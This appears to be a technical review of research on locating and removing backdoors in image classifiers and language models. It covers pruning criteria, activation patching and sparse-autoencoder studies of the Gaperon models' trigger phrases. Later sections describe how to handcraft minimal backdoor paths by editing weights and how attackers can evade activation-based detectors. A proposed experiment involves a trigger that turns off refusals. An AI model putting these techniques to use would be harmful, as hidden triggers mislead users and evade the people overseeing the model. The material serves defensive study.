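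log(*s*/σ) + (σ² + (μ − *m*)²) / (2*s*²) − 1/2

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for clean images, and *m* and *s* are the recorded values. In the example with means 6 apart, the recorded mean is 0.6 above the clean one, the recorded variance is 4.24 instead of 1, and the mismatch is 0.38. With means 1 apart, the mismatch is only 0.006. The defender removes neurons whose mismatch is unusually large for their layer. Ten clean images were enough to remove a patch backdoor, a blended backdoor and a clean-label backdoor.

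Both tests work only if triggered images influenced the network's training. An attacker who edits the weights directly might leave neither trace, and Zheng and colleagues did not test such attacks.

### How the trigger and the architecture affect the result

Zheng and colleagues tested all these criteria on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, before and after pruning the neurons that each criterion selected.

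| Trigger | Before | Weight sensitivity | Lipschitz bound | Entropy | Batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, one target class | 100 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Patch, every label raised by one | 93.9 | 86.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Blended pattern | 99.6 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Reflection, as if in glass | 98.4 | 27.0 | not tested | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| Slight warping of the image | 99.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
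| Different trigger for each image | 97.9 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Differences of a few percentage points in this table mean little, because the results evidently depend on details of the set-up. For weight sensitivity, Wu and Wang reported 0.45% on a patch trigger and 0.46% on a blended one, while this table shows 3.5% and 5.0%.

Weight sensitivity almost completely missed the patch that raises every label by one, possibly because that rule gives the errors no single target class. But Wu and Wang reduced the success rate of another attack with many target classes to 0.86%, so this can't be the whole explanation. Reflections were the hardest trigger for the two pre-activation tests, probably because the clean and triggered distributions are closer together. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, reflections still succeeded 17% to 24% of the time after these tests, while every other attack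 fell below 2%.

Backdoor channels stand out more in some architectures than in others. Zheng and colleagues found that the best threshold for the Lipschitz bound in VGG-16, an older design without shortcuts between layers, was about nine standard deviations, so its backdoor channels must have been extreme outliers. That threshold failed on the other architectures they tried, where three or four standard deviations worked better. Wu and Wang had to remove about 5% of ResNet-18's neurons before the attack success rate was low. When they removed more than 5% from MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, it lost much of its clean accuracy.

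### Planting backdoors in known places

None of these experiments could check directly whether the criteria selected the right neurons, because a backdoor created by ordinary poisoning can form anywhere in the network. In *BDefects4NN*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore planted backdoors in sub-networks they chose. They used four architectures (VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) and three image sets. In each clean network, they ranked the neurons of every layer by their contribution to recognising the target class, then worked down the ranking to form candidate sub-networks. Each sub-network contained either one or two neurons ("narrow") or 5%, 10% or 20% of the neurons from every layer except the last.

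For three of the four attacks, they trained the network further on poisoned data but updated only the sub-network and the final classification layer. For the fourth, they trained a separate sub-network to detect the trigger and swapped it in with no connections to the neurons around it.

Xiao and colleagues kept the 1,654 networks in which switching off the planted neurons lowered the attack success rate by more than 50 percentage points. About 71% of the candidates on CIFAR-10 met this threshold, but only 52% on CIFAR-100. They think fewer did on CIFAR-100 because having 100 classes leaves a network with fewer redundant neurons. Across the networks they kept, switching off the planted neurons lowered the attack success rate by an average of 89 points and clean accuracy by an average of 10.

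They then scored how well each criterion found the planted neurons:

score = *C* × *P* / *U*

*C* is the share of the planted neurons' total contribution to the trigger response that comes from the ones the criterion selected. *P* is the number of planted neurons, and *U* is the number of neurons that are planted, selected or both. Suppose four planted neurons contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A criterion that selects the first two and two neurons that were not planted scores *C* × *P*/*U* = 0.7 × 4/6, or 47%.

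The test was easier than real defence because Xiao and colleagues told each method how many neurons to select in each layer, which a real defender wouldn't know. Two of the criteria search only the penultimate layer. The one from fine-pruning selects neurons with low activity, and the one from *Neural Cleanse* selects neurons that react to a reconstruction of a possible trigger. The table gives average scores, in percent, for the four architectures on CIFAR-10. The last row is the expected score for choosing the right number of neurons at random in every layer.

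| Criterion | Narrow | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 81.8 | 39.1 | 27.5 | 18.8 |
| Weight sensitivity | 34.3 | 39.1 | 36.7 | 34.2 |
| Low contribution to clean predictions | 4.6 | 11.4 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| Reconstructed trigger (penultimate layer) | 12.2 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Low activity (penultimate layer) | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Random choice | under 1 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 11.1 |

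The Lipschitz bound identifies backdoor neurons very well when there are only one or two per layer, but not much better than chance when they make up a fifth of the network. This is probably because a backdoor that spreads over many channels doesn't need unusually large weights in any of them. The outlier threshold from the toy layer can't be the reason, because Xiao and colleagues fixed the number of neurons to select. Weight sensitivity holds up better as the backdoor grows, though its average score never reaches 40%.

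The low-activity criterion scored 0.00% for the narrow backdoors in both VGG networks. The criterion based on a reconstructed trigger scored 21% and 22% in the same layer, so the layer's backdoor neurons were not its least active ones. This is further evidence that a backdoor doesn't need idle neurons. It is weaker evidence of where training would naturally put one, because Xiao and colleagues deliberately planted backdoors both in neurons that matter to the normal task and in neurons that don't.

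That limitation applies to all the scores. When an attacker poisons the data and every weight can change, many neurons may each learn a small part of the backdoor. Xiao and colleagues avoided this situation because there is no clear right answer about which neurons carry the backdoor. Their filter also excluded networks in which the backdoor largely survived without the planted neurons.

The size of the sub-network can matter more than the type of trigger. In additional tests on VGG-13, Xiao and colleagues used DFST, an attack that changes the style of the whole image. The Lipschitz bound scored 77% for narrow backdoors but only 3.4% for backdoors that occupied 5% of each layer, hardly better than chance. The score for weight sensitivity fell from 57% to 17%. The way the backdoor entered the network also mattered. On ResNet-18, weight sensitivity scored 21.9 points lower for swapped-in sub-networks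 than for backdoors trained with a patch.

On average, the criteria scored about 2.2 times as high on the VGG networks as on the ResNets. Xiao and colleagues suggest that skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make backdoor neurons in ResNets harder to find.

### Cutting the backdoor in one layer

Pruning can disable a backdoor even if the defender has found only a small part of it. For the narrow backdoors in VGG-13, the criterion based on a reconstructed trigger scored 21%, but removing the neurons it selected lowered the attack success rate by 84.8 points and clean accuracy by only 0.8. The trigger's effect has to pass through each layer in turn, so removing neurons in one layer can stop it. For example, in a ten-layer network with one equally important backdoor neuron in each layer, a defender who selects only the backdoor neuron in the ninth layer scores 10%, but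 removing it disables the backdoor.

When Xiao and colleagues retrained the selected neurons in VGG-13 on clean images instead of removing them, the attack success rate fell by only 1.57 points, which showed that much of the backdoor remained. The backdoor neurons in other layers could become a problem again if someone reused those layers in a new network.

Removing the selected neurons from the penultimate layer worked less well in networks with skip connections, lowering the attack success rate by 33 percentage points in ResNet-18 and 22 in ResNet-34. This may be partly because skip connections let the signal bypass the layer. The criterion also selected fewer of the backdoor neurons in these networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

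Wu and Wang compared the effects of removing neurons at different depths in a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and an output layer. Removing two neurons from the second convolutional layer lowered the attack success rate to 0.43% and kept clean accuracy at 99.04%. Removing 150 neurons from the fully connected layer left the attack success rate at 4.42% and clean accuracy at 92.48%. The backdoor apparently passed through very few channels in the second convolutional layer and then spread across more neurons in the fully connected layer.

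The backdoor also depends on layers after the second, which have to turn the signal from those two channels into the target label, and the network may start to detect the trigger in the first layer. Topological analysis of a backdoored classifier found links between shallow and deep layers, which also suggests a path through the network rather than a single critical layer. Pruning may simply work best in the layer where this path passes through the fewest channels.

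Even a defender who finds every backdoor neuron may not be able to remove the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy. Xiao and colleagues also removed exactly the neurons they had planted. For narrow backdoors on CIFAR-10, this lowered the attack success rate by 92 to 99 points and had almost no effect on clean accuracy. For backdoors in 20% of each layer, it also lowered clean accuracy by 38 to 51 points, because the network needed those neurons to classify ordinary images too.

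### Other architectures

Most of these criteria depend on features of convolutional classifiers. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, normally use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Layer normalisation doesn't store the training data's mean and variance, so the batch-normalisation test can't compare them with the statistics of clean images. The entropy test could still work in principle, because it needs only a neuron's values on the poisoned training set.

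Even a convolutional network can be unsuitable if it isn't a classifier. Xiao and colleagues planted a backdoor in a lane-detection system for cars that uses a ResNet-18 to extract image features. The trigger was two traffic cones. The system has no classes, so they could apply only the low-activity criterion, which scored 4.1%. With the cones in view, the predicted direction of travel was off by 24.8 degrees on average, and pruning reduced this error by 8.5 degrees.

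Criteria that rely on outlying weights may also work less well in larger networks. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on small models with reference sets for comparison. In large, complex architectures, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Their finding is about detecting backdoors, but locating one from a model's weights requires the same traces to stand out.

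Xiao and colleagues also tested a transformer, the 6-billion-parameter language model ChatGLM. They planted a backdoor in 10% of the neurons in each attention layer, so that a short nonsense word in a film review made the model classify the review as negative. Again they could use only the low-activity criterion, this time on the last attention layer. The criterion scored 0.26%, and pruning reduced the attack's success rate on triggered reviews only from 99.70% to 99.63%.

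## Where does a backdoor sit in a language model?

A text trigger often consists of several tokens. To change the next word, the model has to combine information from their positions and carry the result through the remaining layers to the output. Different components may perform these two steps, so two experiments on the same backdoor can locate it in different places without contradicting each other. Much of the evidence comes from activation patching.

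### Activation patching with two runs

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, patch a component's activation from a run with the real trigger into a run on a control text, which has something else in the trigger's place. They measure the component's effect as

Δ = log *p*(*y* | control text, component patched) − log *p*(*y* | control text)

Here *y* is the first token of a continuation in the trigger's target language, and *p* is the probability that the model gives it.

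Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the first French token a probability of 0.30 after the real trigger and 0.001 after a fake one. Copying one attention head's output from the first run into the second raises the probability to 0.003. In natural logarithms, the head's effect is log(0.003/0.001) = 1.10 and the whole gap between the two runs is log(0.30/0.001) = 5.70, so patching this head closes 19% of the gap. The heads' separate effects need not add up to 100%, because some heads work only in combination and others duplicate each other.

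If the control text left out the trigger, patching would also identify heads that respond to any Latin phrase. Lasnier and colleagues therefore made up ten fake Latin triggers for each real one, matching the number of tokens in each word.

### Heads that carry the output language

Lasnier and colleagues studied the Gaperon models, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. Lasnier and colleagues wanted to know whether these backdoors use their own attention heads or the ones that set the output language in ordinary text.

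They took 1,000 English passages, split each into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, and translated both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. To find the trigger heads, they gave the model an English context followed by a real or fake trigger, and measured the probability of the French or German continuation. To find the language heads, they left out the triggers and compared a context in the target language with the same context in English. In both experiments they patched in a head's average activation over many runs, so the result would reflect what the runs had in common rather than the content of one passage.

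At most ten heads stood out in each experiment, so Lasnier and colleagues compared the top ten. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared heads by the number of heads in either set. If two sets of ten have *x* heads in common, the index is

*J* = *x* / (20 − *x*)

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger heads and language heads had five heads in common for French, an index of 5/15, or 0.33, and six for German, an index of 0.43. Across the three model sizes, the index ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads) to 0.43 (six). The expected index for two sets chosen at random is below 0.01.

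Random choice is an easy baseline to beat because it treats all 1,024 heads in the 8-billion-parameter model as equally likely, whereas the strongest trigger heads were mostly in the upper third. Two sets drawn at random from that third would still share only 0.3 heads on average, so depth does not explain the overlap. A stricter test would compare the trigger heads with the heads that matter for some unrelated change of the next word, since a few late heads might score highly for any such change.

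Two other comparisons support the view that the backdoors use existing heads. Italian and Spanish have no triggers in these models, yet they depend on many of the same heads as French and German, so poisoning did not create those heads. For the most strongly shared head in each model, Lasnier and colleagues also compared the average output after a trigger with the average output in ordinary text of the same language. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between French and German outputs was much closer to zero.

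The ablation results are less consistent. Lasnier and colleagues compared removing the shared heads with removing the same number of random heads, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of a text get worse. For German, removing the shared heads raised perplexity by an extra 0.2 to 50, depending on the model, both with the trigger and in ordinary text. For French, it had no significant effect in the two larger models. They suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave these models redundant ways of producing it. That is plausible, but it means that the shared heads carry information about French without being necessary for producing it.

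All these measurements depend on the probability of a French or German word, so they are biased towards components close to the output. To find where the model recognises the trigger, Lasnier and colleagues patched the whole residual stream, one layer and one token position at a time. Information about the trigger collected at its last token between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the 24-billion-parameter model this happened in the first four to seven layers, much as in the smaller models, so recognition may depend on a few early layers rather than a fixed share of the depth. The exception was the German trigger in the smallest model, where the information first appeared at an earlier token and moved to the last one around layer 12.

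### From the Latin phrase to the French word

In the 8-billion-parameter model, three of the attention heads that the French trigger shares with ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30 of 32, far above the layers where the trigger's information forms. Kulumba and colleagues traced the path between those earlier layers and the three heads.

Attention heads gather the Latin phrase into the last token position mainly in layers 3 to 7. No head there recovered more than about 3% of the trigger's effect when patched alone, and the ten strongest heads together recovered 20% to 25%. The model seems to detect each Latin word separately. The success rate stayed above 96% when the three words were rearranged, except when their order was reversed, which lowered it to 69.8%. But when Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts favoured French over English, compared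 with 98% for the intact trigger.

Exactly where this stage starts depends on the control run. Kulumba and colleagues normally replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise, and restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered only 1% of the effect. When they used common English words instead of noise, restoring the same position recovered 47%. The noise apparently damaged the other positions so badly that later heads could not use them. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

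The signal is harder to see in the middle of the network. No MLP block between layers 5 and 30 made a positive contribution when patched, yet corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to distinguish French from English at every layer. The probes classified ordinary French correctly throughout. After a trigger, they mostly classified the activations as English in the middle and later layers, especially layers 17 to 26, and as French only at the end.

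Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in directions orthogonal to those that normally distinguish French from English. The evidence is suggestive at best. They trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences, while the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so many different directions could separate the examples and a probe finds just one. The triggered texts are also English up to the Latin phrase, so a probe that had learned to identify the language of the text so far, rather than of the next word, would correctly classify them as English. Finally, as Kulumba and colleagues point out, the average difference between French and English activations has no stable direction in layers 16 to 29, so there is no clear axis for the signal to be orthogonal to.

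At the output, the MLP block in layer 31 accounted for 62% of the effect, with a standard deviation of 8 points across prompts. Attention in layer 17 accounted for 22%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The role of this attention layer is unclear, because intervening on it did not reliably stop or cause the switch. Lasnier and colleagues report that one of the heads shared by the French and German triggers is in this layer.

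Kulumba and colleagues describe the last token position as a bottleneck for the whole backdoor, but their experimental design partly guarantees this result. They put the trigger at the end of the prompt, so the last position holds the trigger's final token and also produces the next word. Corrupting that position removes part of the trigger in an early layer and the prediction in a late one. Putting ordinary English text after the trigger would show whether the backdoor still depends on a single position.

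### Features that detect and features that control

Kulumba, Antoun and their team then looked for something to remove that would do less damage than corrupting the whole last position. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few of them at a time:

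*x* ≈ *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *x* is the activation, *b* is a constant, *d*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, and *h*ⱼ is the feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given input.

Antoun and colleagues looked for features that were active at the end of a trigger but inactive in translation requests and ordinary training text. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggers it detects with the share of its activations that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. They then removed features from triggered prompts to see whether the model stayed in English, and added them to prompts without a trigger to see whether it switched language.

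At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream all contained perfect or nearly perfect detectors of the French trigger, but features from these three places differed in how well they controlled the model's output. Adding a feature from the residual stream made the model switch to French in 89% of prompts, compared with about 2% for a feature from the attention or MLP output. Removing a set of residual-stream features lowered the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%.

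The near-perfect detection scores don't establish that the features are specific to the trigger. Antoun and colleagues' comparison texts did not include fake Latin phrases like those Lasnier and colleagues used, so a feature that responds to any unusual Latin phrase might score just as well. The same doubt applies to features that detect both triggers. Such features appeared in 13 of 27 layers in the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with none of 10 layers in the 1-billion-parameter model. The attention heads show a similar trend. The French and German triggers share three of their top ten heads in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest. Larger models may therefore handle different triggers with more of the same components, although two Latin triggers that both switch the language are especially likely to share components.

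The German results help to separate the trigger from its effect. Removing features in layer 15 lowered the share of triggered prompts that continued in German from 92% to zero. But in a later comparison across layers, adding German trigger features never made more than 1% of ordinary prompts switch to German. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the training data, less than 1% of which was German. That explanation is doubtful because a German feature from another of their autoencoders, trained on text without triggers and again at layer 15, made 93% of ordinary prompts switch. The model could evidently switch to German along a single direction, so the features that responded to the German trigger were probably not the ones that set the output language.

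In the residual stream after the final layer, the best French feature was active for 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its activations were at triggers. It mostly promoted common French words. Removing it and the other selected features did not stop the backdoor. The model had already switched to French by that point, so these features are a result of the switch rather than its cause.

### Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one

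The three Gaperon studies each compare runs of the same poisoned model. According to Lasnier and colleagues, Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and found that attention deviated in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that this comparison does not separate the components that process the trigger from other changes that poisoning made to the model. Fine-tuning can change attention in many places unrelated to the trigger. The objection limits what the result can show about the backdoor's location, but the result is consistent with their own finding that trigger heads are mostly in the upper layers.

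A comparison of four conditions can deal with part of this problem. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, ran a clean and a poisoned model on the same texts with and without the trigger. They measured the margin *g*, which is the model's score for the attacker's target label minus its score for the original label. The interaction is the part of the change that requires both the trigger and the poisoned weights:

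*I* = (*g* poisoned, trigger − *g* poisoned, no trigger) − (*g* clean, trigger − *g* clean, no trigger)

In Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model used to classify news, a phrase trigger and poisoned weights together raised the margin by 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 and the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, so the remaining 18.2 came from their interaction. The interaction also made up at least 86% of the total when the trigger was a rare word or a writing style. Poisoning therefore changed the output very little on texts without the trigger, although the model's internal activations could still have changed.

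Zeng and colleagues studied those activations with a sparse autoencoder. They sorted the 60 features that most influenced the backdoor by their activity in the four conditions, both for relabelled poison, where the attacker also changes the label, and for clean-label poison. The table gives the number of features for the rare word, phrase and style triggers, in that order.

| When the feature is active | Relabelled poison | Clean-label poison |
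|---|---|---|
| Mainly with the trigger and poisoned weights together | 35, 27, 29 | 10, 12, 16 |
| Normally, but not when the backdoor works | 14, 19, 9 | 6, 14, 13 |
| More with poisoned weights, even without the trigger | 1, 5, 9 | 18, 9, 8 |
| Any other pattern ("mixed") | 10, 9, 13 | 26, 25, 23 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that relabelled poison mostly produces isolated backdoor features, while clean-label poison relies more on features the model also uses for normal inputs. A plausible explanation is that relabelled poison requires the model to override the content of the text, whereas in clean-label poison the trigger only adds to evidence that already supports the label. If their conclusion holds, the feature reuse in the Gaperon models is not typical of every backdoor.

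However, the features in the table's first row may not be specific to the backdoor, because the comparison apparently uses only texts from the original class. For example, an attack might make the model label business news as sport. An ordinary "sport" feature would be inactive on business news in the clean model, with or without the trigger, and in the poisoned model without the trigger. It would become active when the backdoor changed the answer, so the sorting rule would classify it as a backdoor feature. Running ordinary sports news through the model would reveal the mistake.

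Zeng and colleagues also reset suspicious features to the values they would have in a clean fine-tuned model, which lowered the attack success rate to 15.4% or less in every setting. This shows that some of the autoencoder's features matter for the backdoor. It doesn't confirm the four categories, because the researchers used a different method to choose which features to reset, based on how far each feature's activity departed from its activity on clean texts.

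### One head or many

Researchers first became interested in attention heads in smaller models that classify whole texts, such as BERT. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes attention drift, in which some heads of a backdoored model give very large attention weights to the trigger instead of the meaningful words. In one example without a trigger, the word "brilliant" contributed most to the model's prediction. When a text contains a trigger, both the attention and the largest contribution in the drifting heads shift to the trigger. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2026) likewise found in *Unmasking Backdoors* that the trigger dominated both attention and gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each token. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers produced highly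 consistent attention patterns in certain heads across several models.

A high attention weight, like a high activation, doesn't show that a head influences the answer. A backdoor can also work without strong attention drift toward its trigger. In Gaperon's early layers, where the last position gathers information from the Latin trigger phrase, that position's average attention weight on any one trigger token reached only about 0.10 to 0.12.

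Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for the causes of backdoors in fine-tuned language models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, a later version of this work, uses a probe to show that the model's representations contain backdoor features, and then identifies the attention heads responsible. According to *SafeSeek*, each head's score is how much removing that head affects the attacker's target output, on average. Yu and colleagues then combine the most important heads into a single direction. Adding this direction to the model's activations strengthens the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens the backdoor.

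Single attention heads can have large effects in such models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that made one head at a time attend equally to all tokens. In the layers that mattered most for the backdoor, this lowered the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger.

Such figures may exaggerate the importance of a head when the attack success rate counts only one exact output. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the removal and steering results of Yu and colleagues on two 7-billion-parameter models. It argues that the usual measure treats a backdoor as gone if the refusal it causes changes from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry". A head that affects only the wording could then appear to carry the backdoor.

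In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) backdoored a version of GPT-2 that reasons without writing words, and found that no single head was important. The model has 144 heads and takes three reasoning steps. The final activation from one step becomes the input to the next, so the intermediate steps are lists of numbers. Removing one head lowered the attack success rate by at most 0.03 (3 percentage points), whereas Parekh cites an effect of 0.90 for a single head from Yu and colleagues. The table shows the results when Parekh removed more heads on a true-or-false logic task.

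| Heads removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 97% |
| 5 | 91% | 91% |
| 8 | 79% | 73% |
| 10 | 70% | 63% |

Parekh concludes that the backdoor is spread across the network. The table supports this for the first few heads, but the later rows are hard to interpret. A model that guessed at random would score 50% in both columns, so removing ten heads may have damaged the model's reasoning rather than its backdoor.

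Parekh contrasts this result with backdoors that work through ordinary tokens, but reasoning in numbers may not explain the difference. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, which uses ordinary text, no early head recovered more than about 3% of the trigger's effect either. The two measurements aren't equivalent, since Parekh removed heads from a working backdoor while Kulumba and colleagues restored them to a broken one. Still, the Gaperon result shows that a token trigger doesn't need a dominant head at every stage. Fine-tuning on a short attack might concentrate a backdoor more than pre-training does, but none of these studies compared the two on the same model and trigger.

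### What a probe can find

In Parekh's model, a linear probe on the activations of the first reasoning step separated triggered from clean inputs perfectly. Its AUC, the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one, was 1.0. This is consistent with the failure to find an important head, because a probe adds up small differences across many activations and can detect a signal even if no single component carries much of it.

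The probe also doesn't show where the backdoor acts. Parekh's attack changes the embedding of the trigger word, so triggered inputs are different from the start, and every later layer could contain traces of that difference. Even a clean model represents a text differently when a rare word is added. A useful control would be to train the same probe on a clean model, or on another rare word in the poisoned one.

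In a 12-layer model, Parekh found that clean and triggered inputs followed nearly identical paths through the first half of the network. The model's predictions for the two diverged from layer 8 on the logic task and layer 10 on a graph-reasoning task. This is the better evidence of where the backdoor changes the answer. On the graph task, however, applying the model's output layer to each reasoning step separately still gave the correct answer, even though the final answer was always wrong. The effect seems to depend on the combination of steps. Alternatively, each step may contain the wrong answer in a form that the output layer can't decode, just as the language probes missed the French trigger in Gaperon's middle layers.

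The attacker also affects how well probes and similar detectors work. In tests in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), activation-based detectors reached an AUC above 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned the backdoor well. The same paper cites a 2024 finding that an attacker can defeat such detectors by penalising differences between clean and triggered activations during training. Parekh tried a similar approach and could not lower the probe's AUC below 1.0. But that probe had labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have. A method that grouped activations without labels reached an AUC of 0.555, little better than chance.

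### Recognition, transmission and effect

Most of the apparent disagreement about early and late layers arises because experiments measured different stages, either recognising the trigger or producing the effect. The Gaperon models recognise their triggers in early layers, usually within the first quarter of the network. The last MLP block and the late heads that they share with ordinary language belong to the effect stage. The divergence that Parekh found in the upper third of the network also concerns the effect. The later-layer deviations that Baker and Babu-Saheer found probably do too, although their comparison can't establish this.

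A backdoor can need both attention heads and MLP blocks. A trigger of several tokens needs attention heads to combine its information, and an MLP block can then turn that information into a different output. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, studied whole modules rather than individual neurons and concluded that MLP blocks were the most important part of the backdoor. Finding important attention heads in another model does not contradict this result.

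Whether a backdoor has dedicated components or reuses existing ones may likewise depend on the stage. Gaperon could already write French, so it needed no new components to produce the effect. But a made-up Latin phrase has no connection with French in ordinary text, so training must have changed some weights to recognise the phrase and link it to the output language. Those changes could still be in components that also do other work. The least certain part is how the signal travels between the two stages, because the main evidence for a separate route comes from probes that may have measured the wrong thing.

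This picture fits the weak claim about spare capacity better than the strong one. A model may need little extra capacity if it only has to learn to recognise the trigger and link it to abilities it already has, and none of the experiments required idle neurons or attention heads.

### What a harmless trigger cannot show

Language switching is convenient to study because researchers can measure it automatically and don't have to create a dangerous model. It also makes it easy for a backdoor to reuse existing components, because Gaperon already writes French in normal operation and nothing in its training discourages this. Antoun and colleagues point out that a harmful backdoor may have to produce behaviour that safety training normally suppresses. It might weaken the components that cause refusals, bypass them, or use dedicated components of its own. The overlap between trigger heads and language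 heads doesn't indicate which of these is most likely.

The switch to French also takes place at a single word. Once the model has written one French word, that word makes further French more likely, so the backdoor may have little further effect. A backdoor that inserts a flaw into a long program might have to remain active for hundreds of tokens and take effect only at a suitable point. Patching the first output token would then reveal very little, and the signal might have to pass through many positions instead of one.

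Fixed phrases are also easier to trace than other triggers. With a Latin phrase, researchers know which tokens to replace and can construct a fake version of the same length. If the trigger is a date, a topic or a combination of circumstances, the model may recognise it much later than the first quarter of the network, and even the recognition stage could mostly reuse the model's general features for understanding text.

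Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing circuits in the same way. To find out, a researcher could adapt their method by planting a trigger that turns off refusals in an otherwise safe model, then comparing the heads that carry the trigger with the heads that normally control refusal. The experiment would still need fake triggers as controls, as well as ordinary requests that the model should answer, to check that any shared heads are involved in refusal rather than the general choice of the next word.

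## How much of a network does a backdoor need?

Poisoning experiments are a poor guide to how small a backdoor can be, because the training process determines how many neurons take part. Editing the weights directly is more informative because the experimenter can choose the neurons. If a backdoor works with only a few of them, the minimum is no larger than that number.

### A path through the network

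Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, edited trained image classifiers across four datasets and four architectures so that a path of neurons led from the trigger to the target class. They changed 3% to 10% of the neurons in each fully connected layer, and typically one to three filters in the first convolutional layer. The attack success rate was at least 96% in every case, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

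Hong and colleagues did not try to minimise the number of neurons they edited, and they designed the edits to survive defences, which may have taken extra neurons. They note that a single neuron can compute a logical "and", "or" or "not", and they sketch a toy backdoor made of two neurons. A real classifier needs more than two mainly because the signal has to pass through every layer.

They switched off filters one at a time to find neurons they could use. For about 90% of the filters, switching off that one alone lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Filters can substitute for one another, though, so removing all of these together would presumably wreck the classifier.

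*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) got closer to the minimum with a path of one neuron per layer (one filter in a convolutional layer). The backdoor worked on 100% of triggered test images in all ten combinations of image set and architecture tested, which ranged from small digit classifiers to ResNet-101 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In ResNet-18, such a path takes up about 17 of the 4,810 neurons, or 0.35% (calculated from these counts).

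On digits, a two-by-two-pixel trigger was enough. An optimised adversarial perturbation under the same conditions succeeded only 9.84% of the time, which is about chance with ten classes. So the edits must have created the response to the trigger rather than exposed a weakness the network already had.

### What the normal task loses

Cao and colleagues prove that if a clean input doesn't activate the path, the edited network gives the same output as the original network with the path's neurons removed. The loss of clean accuracy therefore measures how much those neurons contributed to the normal task. On ImageNet, none of the 50,000 clean test images activated the path, so the loss of its neurons accounts for the entire drop in accuracy, which was 2.6 percentage points in ResNet-50 and 2.7 in ResNet-101. On the simpler image sets, accuracy fell by between 0.02 and 1 point.

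In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) replaced a randomly chosen path with a tiny network trained to recognise the trigger. A path one channel wide was usually enough. It took up less than 0.05% of VGG-16's capacity, and the median attack success rate was above 99% for every architecture. The loss of clean accuracy varied much more. The table shows the median loss over ten trials, in percentage points.

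| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.24 | 1.28 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | 0.64 | not tested |
| ResNet-110 | 3.45 | not tested |
| ResNet-101 | not tested | 5.68 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.37 | 13.56 |

Qi and colleagues attribute the differences to width. The usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-110 has layers with 16 channels, so a single channel is 6% of such a layer. The narrowest layer in VGG-16 has 64 channels, so one channel is 1.6% of it. This fits the weak claim's prediction about networks with little spare capacity.

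It isn't a clean test of that prediction, because the architectures differ in depth and skip connections as well as width. The choice of path also matters. Qi and colleagues found that paths in the same network contributed very unequally to its accuracy, which may be why their loss on ResNet-101 was twice what Cao and colleagues measured.

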